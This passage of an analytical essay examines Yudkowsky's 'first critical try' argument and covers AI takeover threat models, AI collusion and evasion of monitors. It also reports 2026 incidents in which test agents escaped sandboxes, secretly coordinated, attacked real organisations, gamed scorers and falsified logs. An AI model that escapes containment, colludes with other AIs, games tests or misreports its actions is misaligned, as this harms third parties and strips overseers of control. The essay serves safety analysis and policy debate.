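Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher whose 2022 risk estimate appeared earlier, argues that the idea of a "first critical try" is trivial in one sense. An action is a critical try if it rests on an assumption and would be disastrous if that assumption were false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and would not live to learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Similarly, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, whatever its cause. The claim that AI involves a critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely.

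One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether every threat of extinction would then count as "one-shot", including an asteroid on course for Earth. The most useful reply was that a try is critical when it is itself likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid sets a deadline, but with enough warning, people could try again if their first mission to deflect it failed. A misaligned superintelligence, by contrast, could stop anyone from building a better one.

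Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They generally do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. For example, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface. Carlsmith thinks the worry about AI is really that developers cannot practise in this way, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

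Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar point in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay by treating "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is hardly a first, even with a new crew. Kokotajlo expects the critical moment with AI to be much more of a first. The AI may come from a new training process, and it may change its aims after encountering ideas in its work that never came up in testing.

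The most serious difference is that an AI may be able to tell when it is being tested. Rockets and cars cannot, so engineers can replace an astronaut with a dummy and expect the rocket to behave the same way. Kokotajlo compares AI to a space capsule whose software contains a marker for "this is a test" that other parts of the program can read but engineers cannot remove.

This analysis also suggests that developers could prepare for the critical try by running more realistic tests on systems very similar to the final one. Monitoring and layers of backup would help too, since people could catch a failure before it became permanent. For that reason, Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in tools that examine the inside of a model.

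### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith connects the critical try to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, humanity is safe because AI cannot take over, but afterwards its safety depends on AI not trying to. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage and thinks people may be able to prevent some from arising.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any AI from gaining this advantage, and should try to. They would have to spread power widely enough, and keep defences strong enough, that no single system could overcome everyone else. This would be difficult if one AI improved very quickly, for instance by redesigning itself.

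A group of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate to do so. This is harder to avoid, because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. A company might need one AI to protect its network from an AI hacker, and another to supervise an AI assistant whose work no person can follow. If the protecting AIs joined the ones they were meant to guard against, people might have no way to stop them. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that do not act on their own and whose properties people can check, and denying AIs any unmonitored way to communicate. He doubts that these measures would work for long against highly superintelligent systems.

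Even AIs that never communicate could overwhelm people if enough of them sought power at about the same time. Carlsmith calls this a *short-term correlation* advantage and considers it the hardest kind to avoid, because cutting off communication does not prevent it. A war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many AIs at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to act if they hoped to share in its success or expected a crackdown if it failed.

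Some invented numbers show how much correlation matters. Suppose that 20 AI agents each have a 5 per cent chance of seeking power in a given month, and that people can deal with up to nine at a time. If the agents decide independently, the chance that ten or more seek power in the same month is about one in 90 million. If they are copies of one model and all respond to the same event in the same way, the chance is 5 per cent.

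AIs gain a *long-term correlation* advantage when many of them escape or seize resources one after another over a longer period, and people fail to contain them quickly enough. Carlsmith thinks this is easier to prevent than the short-term kind. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have recovered from the first escape before the second begins.

Carlsmith mostly has superintelligent agents in mind, but the last three kinds do not depend on any single system being extraordinarily capable. Many AIs that were each fairly easy to stop could have an advantage together. The danger would then grow as customers put more agents to work. There might be no particular launch that anybody could recognise as the critical try, so the critical point could pass unnoticed.

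An AI could also face a critical try, because it has no experience of taking over the world and people might shut it down after a failed attempt. Several readers raised this point against Yudkowsky, and it is a good reason to doubt that the first attempt would succeed. But if an AI's plan fails without anyone noticing, it can try another, and if people catch and delete it, a later model may try instead. Humanity therefore has to survive every attempt, and even a failed one could kill millions, as Sotala's "desperate AIs" illustrate.

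### How much weaker systems can teach

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims: that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted that some failures would be final but expected researchers to learn a lot by ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, now at Anthropic, and Carlsmith made related points, such as that AIs may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study it.

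Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that he had never claimed that experiments teach nothing. NASA learned a great deal from its earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without that experience. France also learned from the First World War, but in both cases the lessons were insufficient.

Marks replied that there is some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. How much preparation helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Both sides agree that there will be critical tries and that people can learn something from earlier systems. They disagree about how much people can learn, and the historical cases cannot settle that for AI.

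One reason to expect little from a low-stakes test is that it may leave out what matters most. Yudkowsky's example is that you can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a dishonest person would return the ten to get the billion. Another commenter compared gradual AI development with testing larger and larger nuclear weapons to see whether one might ignite the atmosphere. A successful small test is reassuring about a large one only if there is some reason the small test would have revealed the problem.

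The main reason for optimism is that weaker AIs can do useful work as well as serve as test subjects. They could strengthen the world's defences and do much of the research on aligning their successors. *Alignment is not solved*, an optimistic essay despite its title, argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability can too.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) already provides some evidence for this. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten known failures, including deception and flattery, out of a model. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had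 up to eight hours each.

This result is impressive, but researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so an AI that proposed a flawed fix would get a bad score. Nobody has such a score for whether a superintelligence would be safe, so a flawed or dishonest solution could go unnoticed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay therefore suggested that the critical try might be when people hand alignment research over to AI. The later steps may be fairly safe if those AIs do the work well, but people may not find out in time if the AIs do it badly or sabotage it.

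AI developers could also learn about a danger from a weaker system but fail to act on it or to inform the people who need to know. Yudkowsky mentions Chernobyl as a case where engineers had a worked-out theory of why the reactor should not explode. A reader familiar with Russian nuclear engineering added that at least two people had calculated, in secret reports, how it could explode under the conditions in which it later did. A technical fix seemed too expensive, so operators were simply forbidden in the manuals from creating those conditions. But the control room did not display the figure they needed to tell how close they were.

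### A race between drift and correction

Another reader proposed replacing the phrase "one shot" with an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems on course. On this view, failure becomes irretrievable when a system drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it.

In the simplest version, an error of size *x* grows at rate *g* while people correct it at rate *c*. After time *t* its size is

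x × e^((g − c) × t).

If *c* is larger than *g*, errors shrink, and a project can survive any number of them. If *g* is larger, the error grows until it passes a limit *L*, beyond which correction is impossible. Without any correction, the error reaches *L* after a time of ln(L / x) / g.

Suppose an error begins at a thousandth of that limit, so that it reaches the limit after about ten doublings. People have about ten months to notice it and respond if it doubles every month, but only about ten days if it doubles every day. Noticing it when it is half as large gives them only one more doubling period, so the speed of growth matters far more than a modest improvement in detection.

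The three historical cases fit this description. Viking 1 lost its only channel for correction, so *c* fell to zero. On Mars Observer, the vapour built up for months without any sensor detecting it. France misjudged both rates. The German advance was faster than French commanders had planned for, and their own response was slower.

A capable, misaligned AI could affect both rates. It might act faster than people can follow, interfere with their attempts to correct it, or hide its abilities by doing badly on tests. A faulty valve does none of these things, so ordinary control theory covers only part of the problem.

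The restatement also explains why gradual change is not enough to make AI safe. The German army crossed the border one division after another, but France could not build new forts before the next division arrived. Another reader wondered whether an AI disaster might unfold slowly enough for governments to stop it partway, for instance by banning the training of frontier models. That is possible, but governments would need months or years to agree on a ban and enforce it, so it would help against a slow accumulation of power by AI but not against a takeover that lasted a few weeks. Nobody has measured how fast a disaster from advanced AI would unfold or how fast people could respond, and optimists and pessimists disagree largely because they guess differently.

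### Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

The one premise that researchers can partly test today is that lessons will not carry over well enough. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, the AI learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him.

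The obvious first remedy was to train a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In both cases the training closely resembled the test.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave good advice. The AI had no temptation to resist and no tools to misuse. Misbehaviour fell just as far, with about one twenty-eighth of the text of the largest set of direct examples, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail dropped from 65 to 19 per cent, although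 the stories were not about blackmail. In a related test, such improvements lasted through later training with rewards.

These results are evidence that good behaviour can extend beyond the situations in training. They also show how much the details of training matter. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice conversations to fit its principles better. When they skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, about 19 times the rate with it. Developers can find out that such a step matters by training with and without it, which they could not do if the first mistake were fatal.

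Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that carry-over depends on more than the examples. Before the usual alignment training, they gave models documents about how they should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Developers can therefore influence how training carries over, but the resulting differences in values may show only in new situations.

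Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier success, because Kutasov and colleagues found particular methods that carried over well in one area, while Lindsey is describing alignment training in general.

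None of these experiments covers the situation that matters most to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Researchers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, but it then has to behave well on dangerous ones. The blackmail tests use safe inputs because the engineer is fictional. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they have not tested. They also ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

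Some models can also recognise a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first appeared to have no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but had in fact become much better at noticing that the situations were artificial. Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to distrust its good results. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training. The training may even have helped Sonnet 4.5 recognise artificial scenarios, though that is only a guess.

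A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may be treating an obviously invented story differently from a real task, as a person might, rather than plotting anything. Even so, its score is little evidence of how it would behave on real tasks, and Kokotajlo's worry about the capsule that can detect a test no longer looks hypothetical.

Developers have tried to get around this by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers have also built a collection of records of evasive behaviour that exploit blind spots in the best automatic monitoring systems. Lindsey's team is therefore working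 on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If these methods work, they could reveal a hidden aim that does not show in the model's behaviour or written reasoning.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. His view seems reasonable, because although good behaviour can carry over surprisingly far, nobody has shown that it carries over far enough.

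### How likely a final failure would be

Kokotajlo offers a rough starting point. If developers faced only one critical try, with no problem besides the usual human over-optimism, he would put their chance of success at about two thirds. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and a misaligned generation could appear at any stage. With two independent tries and a one-third chance of failure at each, the chance of at least one failure is

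1 − (2/3)² = 5/9,

or about 56 per cent.

However, the tries would probably not be independent. Success with one generation would suggest that the method is sound, and the successful AI could help with the next. In the extreme case, every try would depend on whether the same method works, so the total risk would stay at one third however many tries there were.

If critical tries went on for ever, safety would have to improve quickly. One commenter pointed out that a chance of failure that shrinks with each try can still make eventual failure certain. Suppose it is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* tries is then 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If the chances of failure are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half.

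Kokotajlo thinks sufficiently capable and aligned AIs would eventually find a way to align all their successors, so he does not expect the problem to recur endlessly. Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence beyond a certain level could easily align the next one. The dangerous period would then run from the first AI able to take over to the first one able to solve alignment for good.

The severity of a failure also matters. One reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might just cheat on its tasks or behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, rather than hide its aims and wait for power. Developers would have a good chance of noticing and correcting cheating or erratic behavior. Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive if failed alignment tends to produce an AI that actively resists correction, and the evidence so far does not establish how often it would.

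### Irretrievable failures that need no superintelligence

If humanity survives a failure that cannot be undone and does better next time, the failed attempt was not a critical try in Yudkowsky's sense. AI well below superintelligence could cause failures of this kind.

An engineered pathogen is the clearest case because whoever released it cannot call it back once it is spreading from person to person. It copies itself and can mutate while people try to contain it. People can sometimes eliminate a disease, as they did with smallpox, but only after enormous loss of life. Even if the survivors then tightened the rules on laboratories and AI, they could not reverse the deaths. It also would not help the victims if the AI responsible could not survive without people, as one of Yudkowsky's readers noted.

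A self-copying program could also be very hard to remove. Another reader imagined a language model that spreads like a computer virus and stays permanently on many machines. Removing it might require searching every computer in the world with more than 16 gigabytes of memory. Such a program would not have to be clever enough to take over anything. The harm would depend on what it did with its access and whether it could keep adapting to people's defences.

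Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, is less dramatic but equally hard to reverse. While a developer keeps the weights private, it can change the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, making the model open-weight, it loses these options for any copy that others have downloaded, and those users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The same would happen if a thief stole the weights and posted them online.

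Publishing a model will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Many published models lack dangerous abilities, and better defences can reduce the danger from the others, though this is easier in software than in biology. But a published model may also become more dangerous over time if someone combines it with better tools or finds an ability its developer missed.

Developers may be able to remove some dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing its weights. Anthropic's researchers are studying a way to confine knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses to separate modules, which the developer can switch off. If the method proves reliable, a developer could perhaps publish a model without the riskiest modules, but it would have to decide which ones to leave out before anyone downloaded the weights.

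## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about small failures and warnings

A warning shot is a smaller failure that reveals a danger early enough for people to act on it. Much of the optimism about AI depends on expecting warning shots. In this view, weaker systems will misbehave before stronger ones do, and clumsily enough for people to catch them and repair the damage. Developers and governments will then fix the problem, or slow down until they can.

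This hope depends on two predictions, that AI will fail early and visibly and that people will respond seriously when it does. The first could come true without the second. Both became easier to check in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests.

### Break-ins during tests of hacking ability

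The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's platform. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

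Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

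The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check their method too. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

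Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and announced it the next day.

That announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic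 and the firm that hosted the exercises.

In the most serious case, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. They took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, Claude published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

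The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident through routine security monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to behaviour outside these exercises, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

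In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

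None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, even by California's low threshold. The known harm consists of stolen data and credentials and the work of repairing systems. So weaker AIs have failed first, and the failures were survivable. But they were not always visible. Anthropic found its incidents only when it went looking for them, and nobody knows how many similar ones remain undiscovered at other developers.

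### Faulty tests, or systems that overstep

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than to misalignment. Its models had been told to attack and falsely assured that everything around them was simulated. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents what was off limits. It had also misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared to have no permitted solution. OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' models have. When it later tested the same tendency with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attacks on infrastructure were more than a hundred times rarer. If the set-ups were mainly at fault, better-designed tests would remove much of the danger, and the incidents would reveal little about AI in ordinary use.

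What the agents did after recognising a limit is evidence against this. In all four runs against the company that shared the fictional target's name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually concluded that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' date was 2026. Wijk and colleagues found that agents attacking Hugging Face realised that this was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board in the main phase quickly joined in anyway. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some agents in AISI's exercises overstepped even when they could have completed the task as intended.

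OpenAI's findings also suggest that the tendency existed before the test. During one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and collaborative, the qualities that made it dangerous here.

Both explanations are partly right. The faulty set-ups gave the agents an opportunity and a reason to overstep, but they do not explain why so many continued after recognising what they were doing. That behaviour matters more for the future, because customers will also give agents impossible tasks and connect them to badly configured networks, and agents need to be safe despite such mistakes.

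These agents, however, were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had long-term aims or were waiting to attempt a takeover. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some falsified entries. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the researchers saw, they were intended to fool the scorer, not people, but investigators use the same records to reconstruct what happened.

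The Hugging Face attack also suggests that Carlsmith's advice to deny AIs any unmonitored way to communicate may be hard to follow. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate, then found another after OpenAI closed the first. Most responded similarly to the invitation to join, as copies of one model might. Yet they often got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

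In the third Anthropic incident, the company's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. That is encouraging, but it is only one run, and the model had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were, according to the legal news service Out-Law. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

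### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had a warning well before the break-in. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, while looking for a file that it needed for its task but could not reach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity overwhelmed the shared service and it went down. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, which also wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new board by the next day.

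The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software and repaired that fault. The more important discovery was that agents had learned to cooperate to get around their restrictions, which repairing one service would not stop.

OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, which would have been enough time to respond. But it is easier to detect a known incident afterward than an unfamiliar one as it happens.

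### What developers changed afterwards

Some responses clearly resulted from the incidents. OpenAI stopped the test and locked away the model's weights. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, suspended its hacking tests that same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's review is the best example of a warning at one company protecting people elsewhere, and it happened only because OpenAI had made its incident public.

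OpenAI's disclosure did not prevent AISI's incident. AISI's agents began their unauthorised activity four days later, with open internet access and no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked. AISI had little time to redesign its testing programme, and its agents had not escaped from anything. But it acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

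The causes of OpenAI's August pause are less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing at the critical level, and that the company denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI might therefore have paused in August even without the incident.

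The new monitoring rules match what went wrong in July much more closely. OpenAI now monitors all reward-based training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to justify continuing.

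A month after the August announcement, another research model got around its restrictions. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on OpenAI's report. On 20 September, the model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues when it found a way to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox. After confirming that the chatbot would answer, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues, and the remaining four were requests for help with running web searches, opening web pages or leaving the sandbox by a different route. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company linked the pause to this escape, and that a kill switch had failed.

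This second pause was a much more direct response to a warning. It was also evidence that the earlier changes had not been enough, although OpenAI had not finished making them. Zinner asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should decide alone when it is safe to start again. The question is fair because OpenAI set both the conditions for resuming and the date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that what matters is whether developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that, given market pressure, nothing guarantees they will.

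Two smaller cases are better evidence for the hope. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model had become more persistent but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour. In both cases, OpenAI found a problem while few people were using the model and acted before releasing it.

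In guidelines published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses rewards. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is good that OpenAI found these weaknesses by looking for them, but they suggest that containment will need constant repair as models improve.

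According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to investigate. A dangerous run should therefore stop within about an hour of detection. The agents at Hugging Face took just under 13 hours to go from compromising one server to controlling several clusters, so an hour would have been soon enough. An hour may be too long if attacks get much faster, and none of this helps if the monitoring misses the attack.

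### Outside investigators and the European Commission

A company that investigates itself has obvious reasons to be lenient. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment from OpenAI and praised its openness with records. But they spent only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their narrow scope was a more serious limit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so they could not judge why the company had missed its warnings.

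More permanent arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies can still redact some information. The incidents probably hastened these arrangements, but outside testing of AI models began before them, and neither arrangement proves that a warning changed policy.

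Governments have moved more slowly. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The incidents prompted these inquiries, but the Commission's powers come from the EU's 2024 AI Act, which has let it evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. All these incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests as research.

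### Chernobyl's precursors

The nuclear disaster at Chernobyl is a well-documented case, and it happened despite warnings that came in plenty of time. The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was one of more than a dozen of a Soviet design called the RBMK. In November 1975, power surged in part of an RBMK near Leningrad during a restart, which damaged its fuel and released radioactivity. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, treats the 1975 accident as a sign of major weaknesses in the design. Staff at other plants learned little about the accident.

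In 1983, tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed that an emergency shutdown of its RBMK reactor could make things worse for a few seconds. Operators slow or stop a reactor by inserting control rods into its core, but the RBMK's rods had graphite sections attached to their lower ends, and graphite helps the reaction along. If operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods, inserting them again could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core before reducing it.

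The design organisation informed the other plants and said it would make changes. INSAG-7 found that the organisation had not altered the rods by 1986, and that the restrictions it recommended had not entered the plants' operating instructions. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The manuals set a minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but did not explain why having fewer was so dangerous. At Chernobyl, the operators were far below that minimum when they pressed the emergency shutdown button. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months. Soviet engineers then modified the remaining reactors, so a remedy had been available.

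OpenAI's missed signs resemble what happened after the Ignalina tests. In both cases, some people had seen the problem, but the people running the system did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has been far more open than the Soviet authorities were. It told the public about the attack within a day of tracing it to its own models.

The old warnings about the RBMK still applied in 1986 because the reactor had changed little since 1975. AI models, by contrast, change every few months, and a precaution that was adequate for one may fail with the next, as AISI found with internet access. It is even less certain whether the technical lessons carry over to much stronger systems.

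### What a warning needs in order to work

A warning can prevent a disaster only if somebody notices it, understands what it means and discloses it to the people who can respond, and if those people then act in time. Failure at any of these steps is enough to waste it. Suppose each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that a single warning worked would be

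0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or about 41 per cent. Three such warnings would give a 79 per cent chance that at least one worked, but only if they failed for unrelated reasons. The incidents of 2026 had causes in common. At all three organisations, nobody was watching the agents closely enough as they worked, and people relied on assumptions that suited weaker models.

The three organizations also failed at different steps. Anthropic did not notice its incidents for months, but acted within a day of finding the first signs. OpenAI noticed early but did not understand what it had seen. AISI noticed within days and responded within an hour, but could have acted sooner on what OpenAI had already disclosed. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic most. OpenAI also needed the team that saw the message board in May to be able to stop a test in June.

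Acting in time will be hardest when the remedy is expensive. A small incident may not seem to justify halting the training of a company's best model for months, which would cost far more than stopping one test. People can also get used to incidents. If agents break into a few companies every year and nothing terrible happens, the next break-in may seem normal.

Incidents could also become harder to notice. People caught the agents of 2026 partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, produced a lot of conspicuous network activity, and left messages where investigators could find them. A more capable system might do none of these things. A fall in detected incidents over the next few years could mean that developers have made AI safer or that AI has become better at avoiding detection, and developers will need other evidence to tell which.

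## Why one careless developer among many may be enough

The precautions OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the incidents of 2026 apply only to their own models. Other developers may be less careful, so it matters whether a careful majority can protect the world from the rest. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### Strategies that need one group, a majority or everyone

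Yudkowsky (2008) sorts ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. One group with enough talent, determination and money can carry out a *local* strategy by itself. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations, to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everybody to cooperate, so one person or small group can ruin it by refusing.

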